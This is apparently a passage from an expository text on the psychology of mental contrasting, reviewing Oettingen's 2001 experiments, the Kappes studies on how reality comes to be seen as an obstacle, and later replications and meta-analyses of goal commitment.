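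Some of these women might already have been committed to solving their problem, so in the second experiment the researchers chose the topic, studying abroad, for 95 first-year students. Two weeks later, they asked the students by letter how disappointed they would be if they never went.

The third experiment was again about personal problems and involved 168 women. The researchers measured how energetic the women felt straight after the exercise and, two weeks later, how soon they had taken the two hardest steps towards a solution. In the fourth, 90 young men at two vocational schools thought about improving at mathematics. Two weeks later, their teachers rated their effort and gave them a grade, which the researchers compared with the grade on their last report card.

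The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with participants' expectations of success.

| Experiment | Measure | Contrasting | Indulging | Dwelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | Taking responsibility | 0.27 | −0.16 | −0.08 |
| 2 | Expected disappointment | 0.46 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| 3 | Feeling energetic | 0.56 | −0.06 | 0.17 |
| 3 | Acting promptly | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
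| 4 | Feeling energetic | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 4 | Effort | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| 4 | Improvement in grade | 0.47 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

In the contrasting groups, people who expected to succeed were more committed than people who didn't. In the other groups, expectations made little difference.

In the third experiment, a fourth group wrote about the same mixture of good things and obstacles but started with an obstacle. Expectations were only weakly related to how energetic this group felt (0.21) and unrelated to how promptly they acted (−0.05). Oettingen and colleagues conclude that thinking about both future and reality isn't enough. A person who starts with reality experiences the imagined future as a relief from it, and so doesn't see reality as an obstacle.

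The evidence for the overall pattern is fairly good. For all eight measures, expectations had a significantly different effect in the contrasting group than in the other groups combined. Individual comparisons are less certain because the groups were small and the tests comparing correlations were one-sided. In the second experiment, for example, the difference between contrasting and indulging has a p-value of 0.05 on a one-sided test but about 0.10 on a two-sided one.

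The results are also weaker for people who expected to fail. Contrasting should make them less committed than the other exercises do, but this difference was significant for only three of the eight measures. Among people who expected to succeed, contrasting increased commitment on six measures, although two of these increases were borderline. Effort in mathematics was an exception, because contrasting clearly lowered the effort of students who didn't expect to improve but didn't significantly raise the effort of those who did.

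The eight measures may not all capture the same thing. Correlations were near zero between planning and taking responsibility (0.06) and between feeling energetic and acting promptly (−0.05). Oettingen and colleagues suggest that acting on a personal problem also depends on other people's cooperation. In the mathematics experiment, where cooperation matters less, the measures were more closely related.

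Expected disappointment is an especially doubtful measure of commitment because, on a pleasure-based theory, being disposed to feel bad about not getting something is part of desiring it. The second experiment might therefore show that contrasting changed how much students wanted to study abroad. In the other three experiments, but not the second, the researchers measured the importance of the outcome again after the exercise and found that changes in it did not explain the results.

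Another possible explanation is that contrasting makes the future seem closer. If people care more about feasibility when an action is near, as Perugini and Bagozzi's second study suggests, this alone could make expectations matter more. Oettingen and colleagues tested this by having independent raters judge how near the future seemed in what the mathematics students wrote. On a seven-point scale, the contrasting group's first piece of writing averaged 4.06 and their third averaged 4.03, so contrasting didn't seem to bring the future closer.

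Some models test a desire before an agent pursues it. In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's model, for example, an agent who believes that something is impossible will not pursue it. The participants in Berlin had stated their beliefs about their chances minutes earlier, but in most groups these beliefs had little effect on commitment. The experiments suggest that a belief about feasibility may not be enough if nothing prompts the person to use it.

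The participants in these experiments were choosing how hard to pursue things that might well happen, and their average expectation was around the middle of the scale or above it. None of the experiments involved anything like Noor's desire to talk with her dead grandfather, so we cannot tell from the results whether someone who indulges in an impossible fantasy becomes moderately committed to it.

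Oettingen and colleagues call contrasting rational because it makes commitment follow the chances of success, or more exactly, what the person believes about her chances. They suggest that schools could use contrasting to help students with poor records give up a subject and find a more promising career. This could harm a student who underestimates his ability, since contrasting would lead him to act on that mistake. Indulging would at least keep him trying, and he might discover that he was wrong.

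### Whether reality must look like an obstacle

According to the theory, contrasting works by making people see reality as an obstacle, but the 2001 experiments did not measure how people saw it. Kappes, Wendt and colleagues (2013) measured this in three studies, reported in *Mental contrasting changes the meaning of reality*. They give the example of two students who want to finish an assignment over the weekend and are reminded of a party on Saturday night. The student who expects to finish comes to see the party as an obstacle and finds it less appealing. The student who doesn't expect to finish does not see it as an obstacle.

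In the first study, about 130 students rated how unpleasant they found an obstacle to the exam grade they wanted, such as television. Among students who had contrasted the two by thinking about the grade and then the obstacle, those with higher expectations rated the obstacle as more unpleasant. Expectations had no such effect among students who had thought only about the obstacle, or about the obstacle before the grade. The 92 students who answered a later email showed the same pattern in how hard they were preparing for the exam.

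The second study used a more indirect measure, so that students didn't have to say what they thought of the obstacle. Each student chose a graduate school and summed up an obstacle to getting in with one word, such as "money". On a computer, they then switched at random between two tasks that used the same two keys:

- If a word was white, they pressed the right key if it meant an obstacle and the left key if it meant a help.
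- If a word was coloured, they ignored its meaning and pressed the right key for blue and the left key for yellow.

The student's own word appeared only in colour. If she automatically thought of money as an obstacle, she would lean towards the right key when she saw "money", and so respond faster when it was blue and slower when it was yellow. The difference between the two response times showed how strongly she classed it as an obstacle. The method worked for words in general, with average times of 631 milliseconds when colour and meaning called for the same key and 673 when they called for different ones.

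Among the 115 students analyzed who had contrasted, those with higher expectations showed a larger difference for their own word. This pattern didn't appear among students who had thought about the obstacle first, or in a third group who had written about good and bad experiences with teachers. Since the third group's exercise had nothing to do with graduate school, the result suggests that contrasting changed how students saw their obstacles, rather than that the other exercises hid an existing pattern. Contrasting had no effect on general words such as "barrier", so it hadn't simply made students think more about obstacles.

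In the third study, 65 children from German chess clubs could win lottery tickets by solving two chess puzzles. In one puzzle, the child's own queen blocked checkmate. The solution was to move the queen to a square where a bishop would capture it, then give checkmate with a knight. The other puzzle required a series of moves to trap the king, with no piece in the way.

Before starting, the children wrote about winning the tickets and about something that might prevent it, in one order or the other. Among children with high expectations, those who had contrasted, by writing about winning first, were more likely to solve the queen puzzle than those who had started with the obstacle. The order made no difference to the other puzzle. Kappes and colleagues conclude that contrasting also helps people notice new obstacles. However, the result comes from one puzzle of each type and a small number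 of children.

The first two studies also tested whether seeing reality as an obstacle explained the effect on commitment. Controlling for the unpleasantness ratings reduced the effect of contrasting on exam preparation by roughly 30 to 40%. In the second study, controlling for the reaction-time measure reduced the effect on students' sense of responsibility by about half.

We would expect these reductions if seeing an obstacle strengthens commitment, but also if commitment comes first, because a student who is determined to pass an exam has a reason to see the television as an obstacle. The studies also do not show that a person must see reality as an obstacle to become committed, since much of the effect remained in some analyses. A stronger test would change whether people see something as an obstacle and leave the rest of the exercise the same.

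Kappes and colleagues also had to rely on students' existing expectations, which might reflect ability or confidence. They address this by citing a 2012 study in which Oettingen and two colleagues manipulated people's expectations about their own creativity. People led to expect success did better on a creative task if they then contrasted than if they did a different exercise.

### Later tests

Later work from the same group has mostly supported the theory. *Mental contrasting spurs energy by changing implicit evaluations of obstacles* (Wittleder, Kappes and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies in which people with high expectations had more negative automatic reactions to their obstacles after contrasting. In the study on eating habits, the change in their reactions to tempting food helped explain how energetic they felt, which predicted how healthily they ate over the next two weeks.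 *The emergence of goal pursuit* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2014) reports that contrasting also strengthens the mental association between the desired future and the obstacle, and that this association promotes pursuit of the goal.

In a 2012 study from the same group, Kappes and two colleagues argued that contrasting links an obstacle in people's minds to a way of overcoming it. For someone who wants to get fit, the obstacle might be a lift and the way of overcoming it taking the stairs. FORRT's *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of that study, by Milyavskaya and colleagues in 2026, and classifies it as failed. In the replication, people with low expectations who contrasted did not differ significantly from those who did an irrelevant exercise (p = 0.339).

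The replication analysed more than 300 people, far more than any of the 2001 experiments. It tested the claim about people with low expectations, for which the original evidence was also weakest, so its result does not count against the claim about people who expect to succeed. Contrasting may therefore be better at strengthening commitment to goals that seem feasible than at helping people let go of goals that don't, in which case it would do only half of what a feasibility test should do.

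There is also broader evidence that imagining the future can change behaviour. *Synthesizing the Effects of Mental Simulation on Behavior Change*, a meta-analysis of 123 experiments with 5,685 participants, found a reliable positive effect on average, though it describes the literature as large and inconsistent. It covers many kinds of imagining, so it doesn't test whether contrasting works as the theory describes. An average is also a poor test of the theory. If contrasting made hopeful people more committed and doubtful people less committed by the same amount, its average effect in an evenly divided group would be zero, even though the theory was right.

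Expecting a good outcome may not be enough for contrasting to work. In *Controllability is key*, Clayton McClure (2022) asked 288 adults in the UK about their personal goals during the COVID-19 pandemic. They felt less control over goals related to the pandemic, such as keeping their family safe, than over their other goals. They used contrasting equally often for both, but it did not have its usual benefit for commitment to the pandemic goals. This was a survey, and the pandemic goals may also differ from the others in other ways, such as by causing more fear.

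The finding matters because the 2001 experiments asked people how likely a good outcome was, not how much it depended on them. If only likelihood mattered, Noor could imagine the sunshine, think about the clouds overhead, and become strongly committed to a dry day that she expects but can't bring about. But Oettingen and colleagues explain commitment by people's expectation that they can change the present reality, and Noor doesn't expect that she can change the clouds.
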